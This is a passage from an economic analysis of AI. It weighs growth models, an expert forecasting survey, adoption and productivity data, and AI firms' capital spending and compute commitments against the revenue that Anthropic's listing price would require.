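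Economists call these bottlenecks "weak links". Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, cites computers as a warning. A desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet US growth stayed near 2% a year, according to a summary of his argument in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only once AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

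*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of automation to US history. It estimates that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. But tasks in the model are hard to substitute for one another, so plentiful output from one can't make up for scarcity in another. Software is about 2% of US output, so even unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

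Their results depend heavily on how fast automation spreads. In one case, output is about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026). In their fastest case, where machines improve everywhere as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of their reasoning but predicts annual growth of at least 30% by then, because it expects AI to automate the remaining work sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

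In Merali's experiment, the people using AI were a weak link that better models alone won't remove. On analytical tasks, people without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7. The strongest models working alone scored above 6, but people using AI scored about 4.35 whichever model they had. They improved the weaker models' drafts but made the strongest models' drafts worse. Employers could avoid that loss by letting AI finish the job alone, but only where they can accept the risk of mistakes in unchecked work.

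### What explosive growth requires

If machines can do everything workers do, growth no longer depends on how many workers there are. An economy can invest part of its output in more machines, which then produce more output. Suppose it invests 25% of its output and 5% of its machines wear out each year. If it takes $3 of machines to produce $1 of output a year, the economy grows by about 3.3% a year. If it takes only $1 of machines, the economy grows by 20% a year. So full automation doesn't guarantee rapid growth, because the machines also have to be cheap relative to what they produce.

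Growth in that example is fast but steady. For growth to keep accelerating, AI also has to automate research, so that a larger economy produces more ideas, which enlarge it further. Suppose growth starts at 3% a year and doubles whenever output doubles. The first doubling takes about 17 years, the second 8 and the third 4, and output becomes infinite after 33 years. Physical limits would stop the process long before then, but the economy could become enormous first. Trammell and Korinek (2023), whose review the Forecasting Research Institute summarises, found growth of this kind in models where AI automates both production and research.

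Adding bottlenecks makes the conditions stricter. *Bridging Distant Ideas (2026)* compares several models of this kind:

- Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) find that a growth explosion is possible in principle if AI generates ideas, but sectors that are hard to improve would keep growth limited in practice.
- Jones and Tonetti let AI automate both goods and ideas, but slowly improving human tasks hold back growth.
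- Davidson and colleagues (2026) find that growth can explode despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough. Their model includes a network of innovations and allows for ideas getting harder to find.

*Data-Driven Automation (2026)* derives explosive growth from a different mechanism. In its model, every automated task produces data, which makes that task more productive and helps automate others. Data doesn't wear out as machines do, so it keeps accumulating. Output in the model becomes infinite in finite time, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another and each extra piece of data adds much less than the last. This result depends on the assumption that data will keep extending automation to new tasks, which is plausible for office work that leaves a digital record but harder to believe for nursing or plumbing.

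All these results are conditional, so the models can't show how likely explosive growth is. Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI becomes able to broadly replace human labour. They think regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of controlling AI could each prevent it. In a model by Korinek (2024), productivity grows by more than 18% a year after artificial general intelligence arrives, but wages collapse unless governments redistribute income.

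Explosive growth also takes more than the faster AI research that some labs report. A lab can speed up its research with software and chips alone, but a whole economy can grow by 20% a year only if it builds factories, robots and power stations at a similar pace.

### A survey of economists and AI experts

The most detailed evidence on what experts expect comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which Karger, Kuusela and colleagues published in March 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) predicted that it would remain "the best set of estimates we have" for some time.

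The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample contained 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Answering took about eight hours on average, and most of the experts received $100 an hour. Participants forecast the US economy around 2030 and 2050, first giving their overall view and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030.

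| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews like a capable PhD student; do half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Run laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells; do almost all five-day freelance software jobs; drive taxis anywhere people can drive | 47% | 42% | 41% |
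| Rapid | Outperform people at most cognitive and physical tasks; cut years of research to months or days; help in any home or factory | 14% | 13% | 18% |

AI experts and economists gave slow progress about the same probability. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not companies have adopted it. The best models complete METR's 27-hour tasks about half the time, so AI may have passed the slow scenario's standard for software four years early, though robots are further behind.

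The next table gives each group's median forecast, with the forecast for rapid progress in brackets. Labour force participation, the share of adults working or looking for work, was 62.6% in January 2025.

| Group | GDP growth a year, 2025–29 | GDP growth a year, 2045–49 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (3.3%) | 2.5% (3.5%) | 61.0% (59.1%) | 58.3% (55.0%) |
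| AI experts | 2.5% (3.7%) | 3.0% (5.3%) | 61.1% (60.0%) | 60.0% (54.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (3.7%) | 2.5% (4.0%) | 62.0% (59.0%) | 58.2% (54.6%) |
| Public | 2.4% (3.5%) | 2.8% (4.5%) | 62.0% (60.6%) | 60.0% (57.7%) |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which are near 2%. The economists' productivity forecasts imply that, by 2030, AI will speed up total factor productivity growth about half as much as information technology did in the late 1990s.

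Even if AI progresses rapidly, the economists expect growth similar to the boom after the Second World War. By 2050, that would make the US economy 25% larger than in their overall forecast. They think AI would reduce the labour force by about 10 million people, but they expect unemployment of only 6% because most of those people would stop looking for work. Their median growth forecast is very uncertain, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% a year in the late 2040s.

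In their written explanations, economists most often said that technologies take decades to spread, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 emphasised scientific breakthroughs instead, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

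### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Cunningham had argued before the survey that forecasters disagree "about the AI, not about the economics". If so, evidence of better models should gradually bring them together. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the spread in economists' forecasts of 2030 growth into four parts:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
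| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists' different forecasts for the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists' different probabilities for the scenarios | 0.3% |

Only the 16.1% and the 0.3% represent disagreement between people. By these figures, about 98% of that disagreement is about how AI will affect the economy and 2% is about how capable it will be. The split is similar for growth in the late 2040s, at 19.4% and 0.3%.

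The tiny figure for capabilities follows almost directly from the modest growth forecasts. Economists disagreed widely about the chance of rapid progress. A quarter put it at 6.7% or less, and another quarter at 20% or more. But if rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to growth, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by 0.13 points. If economists expected it to add 20 points, the same move would raise expected growth by 2.7 points.

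Cunningham and the survey team also compared different people. Cunningham looked at published forecasts, from cautious bank projections to predictions of explosive growth, and many of those assume very different AI capabilities. The survey team mainly questioned economists, who were all given the same three scenarios. Economists can disagree with one another about adoption and also disagree with the AI labs about what models will be able to do.

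*FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) is the fullest published criticism of the survey, written by a superforecaster who took part in it. In a related survey from the same organisation, the superforecaster gave rapid progress a 49% chance and predicted US growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate the economy would be about 260 times as large after 20 years, compared with 1.6 times at the economists' 2.5%.

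The author thinks many of the survey's forecasts are too low by a factor of around ten. The author argues that forecasters may be able to treat capabilities and adoption as separate questions for the next few years, but not for ten or more years ahead. An AI that can run most of a company could start new companies and replace rivals that adopt AI too slowly, so the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how AI spreads. This is a strong objection to the survey's 2050 forecasts, but it matters less for the 2030 forecasts because the author expects AI's economic effects to start becoming obvious only around then.

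The sample is another weakness. Karger and colleagues listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, before removing duplicates, and only 30 completed the survey. People who expect AI to change everything within a few years may have been least willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire. The researchers reweighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of those they had invited, but they didn't do this for the AI experts. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group they classed as well known.

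*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* addresses some of these objections. Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. They also accept that two people could imagine different AI capabilities within the same scenario, which would make some disagreement about capabilities look like disagreement about economics. They think this effect was small because those who departed from the written scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robots.

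A separate panel that answered in February 2026 gave rapid progress a higher probability but made nearly the same economic forecasts. The forecasters may have good reasons to think better AI will change growth very little, or they may be anchored so firmly to past growth that news about AI doesn't change their forecasts. The survey results are consistent with both explanations, so the agreement on 2.5% is weak evidence against much faster growth, particularly after 2030.

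### From growth to a limit on AI revenue

A growth forecast puts a rough limit on what AI companies can charge, because customers as a group won't keep paying more for AI than it adds to their output. The calculation for the economists' overall forecast has four steps:

1. US GDP was about $30 trillion in 2025. It is somewhat higher now, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts real growth in that quarter at an annual rate of 4.3%.
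2. If AI progress is slow, the economists expect growth of 2.0% a year. Ten years of that turns $30 trillion into $36.6 trillion.
3. At their overall forecast of 2.5%, GDP reaches $38.4 trillion. The extra $1.8 trillion a year is roughly what faster AI progress adds.
4. Anthropic's listing price requires revenue of about $920 billion in 2036, or $720 billion in today's money. That is 39% of the extra output.

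The same steps work for other forecasts. For estimates that give a total gain over ten years, the table applies the percentage to $36.6 trillion.

| Forecast | Extra US output a year by 2036 | Anthropic's required revenue as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 0.66% in total | $0.24 trillion | 300% |
| Economists' overall view, growth of 2.5% a year | $1.8 trillion | 39% |
| Merali, corrected to 7.2% in total | $2.6 trillion | 27% |
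| Economists if progress is rapid, growth of about 3.4% a year | $5.3 trillion | 13% |
| Merali as published, 19.9% in total | $7.3 trillion | 10% |
| Growth of 10% a year | $41 trillion | 2% |

If Acemoglu's old estimate were still right, revenue from US customers could not justify Anthropic's price. On the economists' current overall view, Anthropic would have to capture an implausibly large share of the benefit, particularly since its rivals need revenue too. Together, the prices of Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI half of SpaceX require about $2 trillion in revenue, or $1.6 trillion in today's money, nearly all of the extra $1.8 trillion.

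But these companies sell worldwide, and the United States produces about a quarter of world output. If AI raised output by the same percentage everywhere, the limits would be about four times as high. On the economists' overall view, Anthropic would need about 10% of the extra output and the three companies together about 21%. Those are still large shares for a few suppliers to collect, but they don't require explosive growth. Poorer countries with fewer office jobs will probably gain less from AI, so the true figures lie between the US and world calculations.

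The limit isn't strict, because AI companies can also take revenue from wages without raising output. If a company replaces a $100,000 employee with $80,000 of AI and the employee never works again, the AI company gains $80,000 even though the economy produces no more. The economists expect some of this, forecasting that workers will receive 52% of US output in 2030 if AI progress is rapid and 55% if it is slow. On a GDP of $30 trillion, that difference is about $900 billion a year, more than Anthropic's required revenue in today's money. But AI companies would receive only part of it, because the money would go to owners of all kinds of capital, including the companies that replaced their staff.

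## Checking the forecasts against adoption and productivity data

If AI is going to add trillions of dollars to output, its effects should appear in roughly this order: people use it, they save time, their companies produce more, profits rise, and national productivity grows faster. The evidence is much stronger for the early steps than for the later ones, which take longer to appear. Part of the gain is also lost at each step.

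### Who uses AI

The US Census Bureau surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks and asks whether they use AI in any business function. Between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that the share had reached a quarter by December and was above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

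The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead, and its numbers are much higher. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that the figures a year earlier were 45%, 23% and 10%, based on a web survey of 23,068 employees.

Much of the difference comes from company size. Suppose a company with 900 employees uses AI and nine companies with 10 employees each do not. Only 10% of the companies use AI, but 91% of the workers work for one that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), based on the Census survey, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

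Gallup's 53% also includes people who have used a chatbot only a few times this year. And some employees use AI without the knowledge of whoever fills in the Census form. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) shows a gap with another survey of individuals too, comparing the Census figure for late 2025 with that survey's finding that 41% used generative AI for work.

Neither survey measures how heavily people use AI, which matters more for revenue than how many people use it. The share of employees using it daily rose by 60% in a year, while Anthropic took in nearly four times as much revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. Most of that growth probably came from existing users doing far more with AI.

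### Time saved

Good measurements of hours saved are scarce, so most of the evidence is opinion. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, and 17% called the effect "extremely positive". Frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most told Gallup that collaboration had not changed.

People are poor judges of how much AI improves their productivity. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and other trials found time savings even with older tools. But *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of US executives, whose companies' measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains they perceived.

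A rough calculation shows how large an effect to expect. Suppose daily users save 10% of their working hours, people who use AI weekly but not daily save 3%, and everyone else saves nothing. Over the past year, the first group grew from 10% to 16% of employees and the second from 13% to 16%. The extra time saved is then

$$0.06\times10\%+0.03\times3\%\approx0.7\%$$

of all working hours. If employers turned every saved hour into output, productivity growth would be 0.7 percentage points higher for that year.

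### Output at one company and across GitHub

Software is the best place to look for extra output, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The target was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

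The company reached that level in the tenth month. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, compared with developers whose use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that using AI raised output 1.46-fold. The 2.09-fold increase also includes the effects of anything that raised output across the whole company. Some of those effects may also come from AI, such as the automated reviewers that everyone received at about the same time.

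The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with developers who hadn't yet started using AI, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods understate an effect that grows with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but that difference may exist because productive developers use AI more.

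The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But the company paid for unlimited AI use and its managers were unusually enthusiastic, so He et al. treat the result as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

The company's bill for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At the April rate, Anthropic would take in about $10,300 a year from each developer. It would need 70 million such customers to reach the annual revenue of $720 billion, in today's money, that its listing price requires. That is more than most estimates of the number of programmers in the world, so either spending per developer has to keep rising quickly or other professions have to start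 spending as programmers do.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed the work further, from the first line of code to the finished product. The researchers combined public records for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparisons with people who were also using AI without the researchers' knowledge.

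The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

| What developers produced | Level after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
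| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits therefore became a 30% rise in releases. Pull requests, which doubled at He's company, are in the middle of this table, so the doubling doesn't show that the company shipped twice as much useful software.

### Why gains shrink along the way

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links, the bottlenecks that Jones describes for the whole economy. Each stage combines what comes from the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. If both matter equally and start at 1, the output of a stage is

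$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $X$ is the code coming in and $H$ is human effort. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

A company can get past that limit by letting AI do the later stages too, as He's company did with code review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is encouraging. But human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, so some problems may not have surfaced yet.

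Customer uptake is another bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found more new apps in most of them but no increase in the use of new apps during the first three months after release. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for themselves, where AI could be helping more.

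Outside software, the losses are harder to measure. An employee who saves an hour may spend it polishing a report that was already good enough. A company that uses AI to win customers from a rival gains revenue without raising the country's output. As a rough illustration, if only a sixth of the earlier 0.7-point gain survived, as between commits and releases in software, productivity growth would rise by about 0.1 points.

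### Profit

In August 2026, 37% of companies in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reported that AI had some effect on their operating profit, the same share as a year earlier. This is weak evidence both for sceptics, who can read it as proof that AI isn't paying off, and for optimists, who can point out that over a third of companies already see results.

"Some effect" could mean 0.1% of profit or 20%, so the share of respondents reporting one can stay flat while the effect grows tenfold. The figure comes from a survey, not company accounts, and few respondents can know what profit would have been without AI. McKinsey also sells advice on using AI, which might bias the answers upwards.

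More fundamentally, profit is a flawed measure of AI's benefits because competition can pass them on to customers. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut their premiums. Customers then gain and national productivity rises, but insurers' profits don't. AI can therefore bring large economic benefits, and healthy revenue for the companies that sell it, even when the companies that use it make low profits.

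Whether companies use AI to replace workers matters more for valuations, because the largest market estimates depend on it. So far there is little sign of replacement on that scale. Executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues attributed their gains mainly to new products and higher demand, and less to cost cutting. In McKinsey's survey, the share of companies that cut staff because of AI was about half the share that had expected to a year earlier. Lichtenberg cites a Goldman Sachs count of 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI, or about one in 800 US workers, compared with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres.

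### National productivity

US output per hour worked grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December. Over the year to that quarter, it grew by 2.4%. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019 and 2.2% since 1947. Productivity is therefore growing faster than in the 2010s, but at about its long-run rate.

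Productivity growth varies too much from quarter to quarter for a single figure to mean much. It was 2.1% in the second quarter, and it must have averaged about 1.3% in the two quarters before that for growth over the year to come out at 2.4%. The Bureau also revises its estimates. In November it put growth over the year at 2.1%, and it had earlier raised its figures for 2024 and 2025 after finding that people had worked fewer hours than it thought. A 0.3-point revision is larger than the 0.1 points that AI might be adding to growth if most of the gain is lost before it reaches the productivity data.

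Output per hour also differs from total factor productivity because it rises when workers simply have more equipment. Spending on data centres can therefore raise output per hour even if nobody has found a good use for them.

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup mostly has causes older than generative AI. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that in March Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the economy but a productivity gain of about 30% in two specific uses.

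AI's contribution is hard to isolate because the national accounts have no separate line for it. In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) estimated it indirectly from industry data. Using their main model, they found that AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs an industry needs. The results were less robust when they assumed a different date for AI becoming widespread.

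The most promising sign comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). That was six percentage points above the sector's average of 7.7% since 2010.

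The sector employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so together they account for roughly 7% of national output. Six extra percentage points of growth in the sector would therefore add about 0.4 points to national growth. However, data centres produce a great deal with very few employees, so the sector's productivity could be rising because companies are selling more AI, whether or not it helps their customers.

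### The productivity J-curve

Optimists explain weak productivity figures with the productivity J-curve, a theory that also predicts better figures later. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson published it in 2021. A general-purpose technology requires companies to redesign their work, train staff and organise their data. These are investments, but accountants mostly record them as ordinary costs, and national statistics largely miss them.

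Suppose a company with 100 employees produces $10 million a year. Ten of them leave their usual work for a year to reorganise the business around AI. Output falls to $9 million and measured productivity falls by 10%, even though those ten people have built something valuable. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the new methods bring output to $10.3 million, 3% above its original level. Measured productivity rises by 14% that year, mostly because the ten people have gone back to their old jobs. Over the whole period, it dips and then climbs above its starting point, like the letter J.

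For a whole economy, the distortion is approximately

$$g_{\text{measured}}\approx g_{\text{true}}-i\,g_i+k\,g_k$$

where $g_{\text{measured}}$ and $g_{\text{true}}$ are the growth rates of total factor productivity, $i$ is hidden investment as a share of output, $k$ is the share of output that the resulting hidden assets earn, and $g_i$ and $g_k$ are their growth rates. Early on, investment grows quickly and the assets are small, so official figures are too low. Later, investment levels off while the assets keep earning, and the figures are too high. For computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that US total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official measures showed.

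The mechanism is credible, but analysts can use it to explain away almost any disappointing number. They can attribute low productivity to investment that is still under way and, if productivity stays low, conclude that the investment is larger than anyone thought.

The formula limits how long the J-curve can account for missing growth. Hiding one percentage point of growth every year requires hidden investment to rise by about 1% of output every year. After five years, US companies would be spending an extra $1.5 trillion a year on it. If all of that went on staff time, it would equal nearly a tenth of what they pay their workers. Surveys of companies would detect reorganisation on that scale, so if they don't, hidden investment is too small for the J-curve to explain the missing growth.

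If the J-curve theory is right, the companies and industries that invested in AI first should also come out of the productivity dip first, which can be tested before the national figures are clear. If the industries that adopted AI earliest are no longer spending more on reorganisation by 2029, but their productivity has grown no faster than that of similar industries that adopted it late, the theory is wrong about AI. The choice of 2029 is a judgement, but the test needs a date set in advance.

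Early evidence is mixed. The information sector fits the prediction, subject to the doubt about data centres. But a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, summarised by TechInformed, found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. At He's company, developers' output rose as soon as they started using AI, with no initial dip.

Brynjolfsson bet the economist Robert Gordon $400 that US productivity growth would average more than 1.8% a year in the 2020s, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). Growth has averaged 2.3% so far, so Gordon needs it to average less than about 0.8% for the rest of the decade. The bet can't show how much AI contributed, because Brynjolfsson would be ahead even if the Federal Reserve economists are right that the pickup has older causes.

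### Early and late indicators

Most of the indicators that change first are of little help in deciding between the breakthrough view and the gradual-change view, because both predict that more people will use AI.

| Indicator | Latest figure | When it responds | How well it separates the two views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms or employees using AI | 25% of firms; 16% of employees daily | Early | Poorly |
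| Spending per user | $856 a month per developer at one company | Early | Moderately, if it spreads beyond software |
| Gain in finished products relative to gain in tasks | 30% against 180% in software | Middle | Well |
| Productivity in early-adopting industries that don't sell AI | No clear result | Middle | Well |
| Profit of companies that use AI | 37% report some effect | Late | Poorly, because competition can pass the gains to customers |
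| National productivity growth | 2.4% over the past year | Late | Well, if it stays far from normal for years |

The third row is probably the most useful before 2028. If AI is becoming able to do whole jobs, it should take over review, testing and release, and finished output should start to catch up with code. So far it has fallen further behind. With autocomplete alone, releases rose by 10% and commits by 36%, so the gain in releases was 28% of the gain in commits. With all three generations of tools, it is 17%. Newer agents have sped up writing code more than the steps after it, as the gradual-change view predicts. If that percentage rises with the models of 2026 and 2027, it would be good evidence for the breakthrough view.

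Two or three years of national productivity growth above 4% would be difficult to reconcile with gradual change, since economists expect total US economic growth of only about 3.5% a year even if AI progresses rapidly. Ordinary productivity growth of 2% to 2.5% through 2028 would support gradual change, but less strongly, because AI could transform the labs' own research before most companies have changed how they work.

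## Setting the cost of the build-out against the profit AI firms can keep

AI can raise national output and still be a poor investment. AI firms first have to recover what they spend on chips and data centres. How much of the remaining benefit they keep, rather than pass on to customers, depends on competition.

### Capital expenditure and compute commitments

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect capital expenditure of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) compiled these forecasts from the companies' announcements.

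| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Some of this spending has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, of which $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, and much of the rest presumably went to warehouses and deliveries. But the four companies together spent 84% more that quarter than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

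Frontier labs rent most of their computing capacity, so their costs appear mainly as commitments to pay. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). OpenAI said in late 2025 that it had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years, though it later told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The labs' rent pays for the cloud companies' data centres, so adding these sums to the cloud companies' capital expenditure would count the same chips twice.

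Reports of Anthropic's total commitments range from $475 billion to $901 billion, depending on what they count and when:

- The $518 billion figure comes from a confidential draft of the prospectus that Reuters saw in September. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* gives the parts: $161.2 billion for equipment leases involving the chip company Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's xAI, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for the chipmaker AMD.
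- The public prospectus in October included at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, or as much as $750 billion with chip leases, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.
- From the same document, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, added $417 billion of deals to $125–150 billion of extra capacity for 2028 to 2031, which gives $542–567 billion.
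- An amendment on 2 November put all purchase commitments and leases, including those signed in October, at $895.4 billion, as Rijo reported. Another amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion.

The totals above $600 billion are therefore higher mainly because they include more of the leases and newer deals. Even the $900.9 billion total may be incomplete. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, notes that Anthropic's table of obligations leaves out the extra Google chip capacity for 2028 to 2031. Including it would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

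Anthropic had to pay about 80% of the $518 billion whether or not it used the capacity, but it could cancel most of the xAI deal with 90 days' notice.

When Anthropic's compute commitments fall due matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 28% a year, the rate needed to justify its listing price, the company would take in roughly $600 billion in total by the end of 2030. The commitments due by then would use three-quarters of that, leaving too little to cover salaries and other costs and still earn a 27.5% margin.

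Anthropic's revenue would need to grow about 52% a year until 2030 to keep compute at 48% of revenue, its share in the second quarter. That growth would bring revenue to about $164 billion in 2028, while investors expect $190 billion to $200 billion. The compute commitments look affordable if investors are right, but Anthropic could still run short of cash even if its growth would eventually justify the share price.

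Anthropic's customers have committed to much smaller payments. In June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that it plans for a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. Its cash and short-term investments of $131.9 billion in September, plus about $105 billion from the listing and the accompanying private sale of shares, would cover more than half of the payments due by 2030.

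### How much revenue the equipment has to earn

Suppose cloud companies buy $700 billion of equipment and need a 10% yearly return. Electricity, staff and other running costs take 40% of their revenue, so the operating margin before depreciation is 60%. The yearly revenue they need is

$$R=\frac{K}{m}\times\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

where $K$ is the cost of the equipment, $m$ is the margin, $r$ is the required return and $n$ is the useful life in years. The second fraction works like a mortgage payment, since it repays the cost and the return in equal yearly amounts.

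With a life of six years, the equipment has to produce $161 billion of cash a year, which takes $268 billion of revenue. With a life of three years, it has to produce $281 billion a year, which takes $469 billion. Halving the life raises the required revenue by 75% rather than 100% because the owner gets the money back sooner and so needs less total return.

| Assumption | Cash needed each year | Revenue needed each year |
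|---|---|---|
| Everything lasts six years | $161 billion | $268 billion |
| Everything lasts three years | $281 billion | $469 billion |
| 65% servers lasting six years, 35% buildings lasting 20 | $133 billion | $222 billion |
| The same split, with servers lasting three years | $212 billion | $353 billion |
| Everything lasts six years, but income falls by 25% a year | $272 billion in the first year | $454 billion in the first year |

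The 65% and 35% are Google's split of its technical spending in the third quarter. A chip's physical lifespan can be misleading. As the last row shows, a chip that runs for six years while its rental price falls by a quarter each year has to earn almost as much at first as one that stops working after three years.

The labs that rent the chips have to earn this cloud revenue from their own customers. Anthropic spends about half its revenue on compute. If that were typical, $268 billion of cloud revenue would require about $540 billion in AI product sales, more than twice Damodaran's estimate of $250 billion for the whole industry today. The true requirement is lower, since Meta and Google also use their chips to sell advertising. But the calculation covers only one year's purchases, and another $700 billion of equipment next year would require a similar amount of additional revenue.

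### How long chips stay useful

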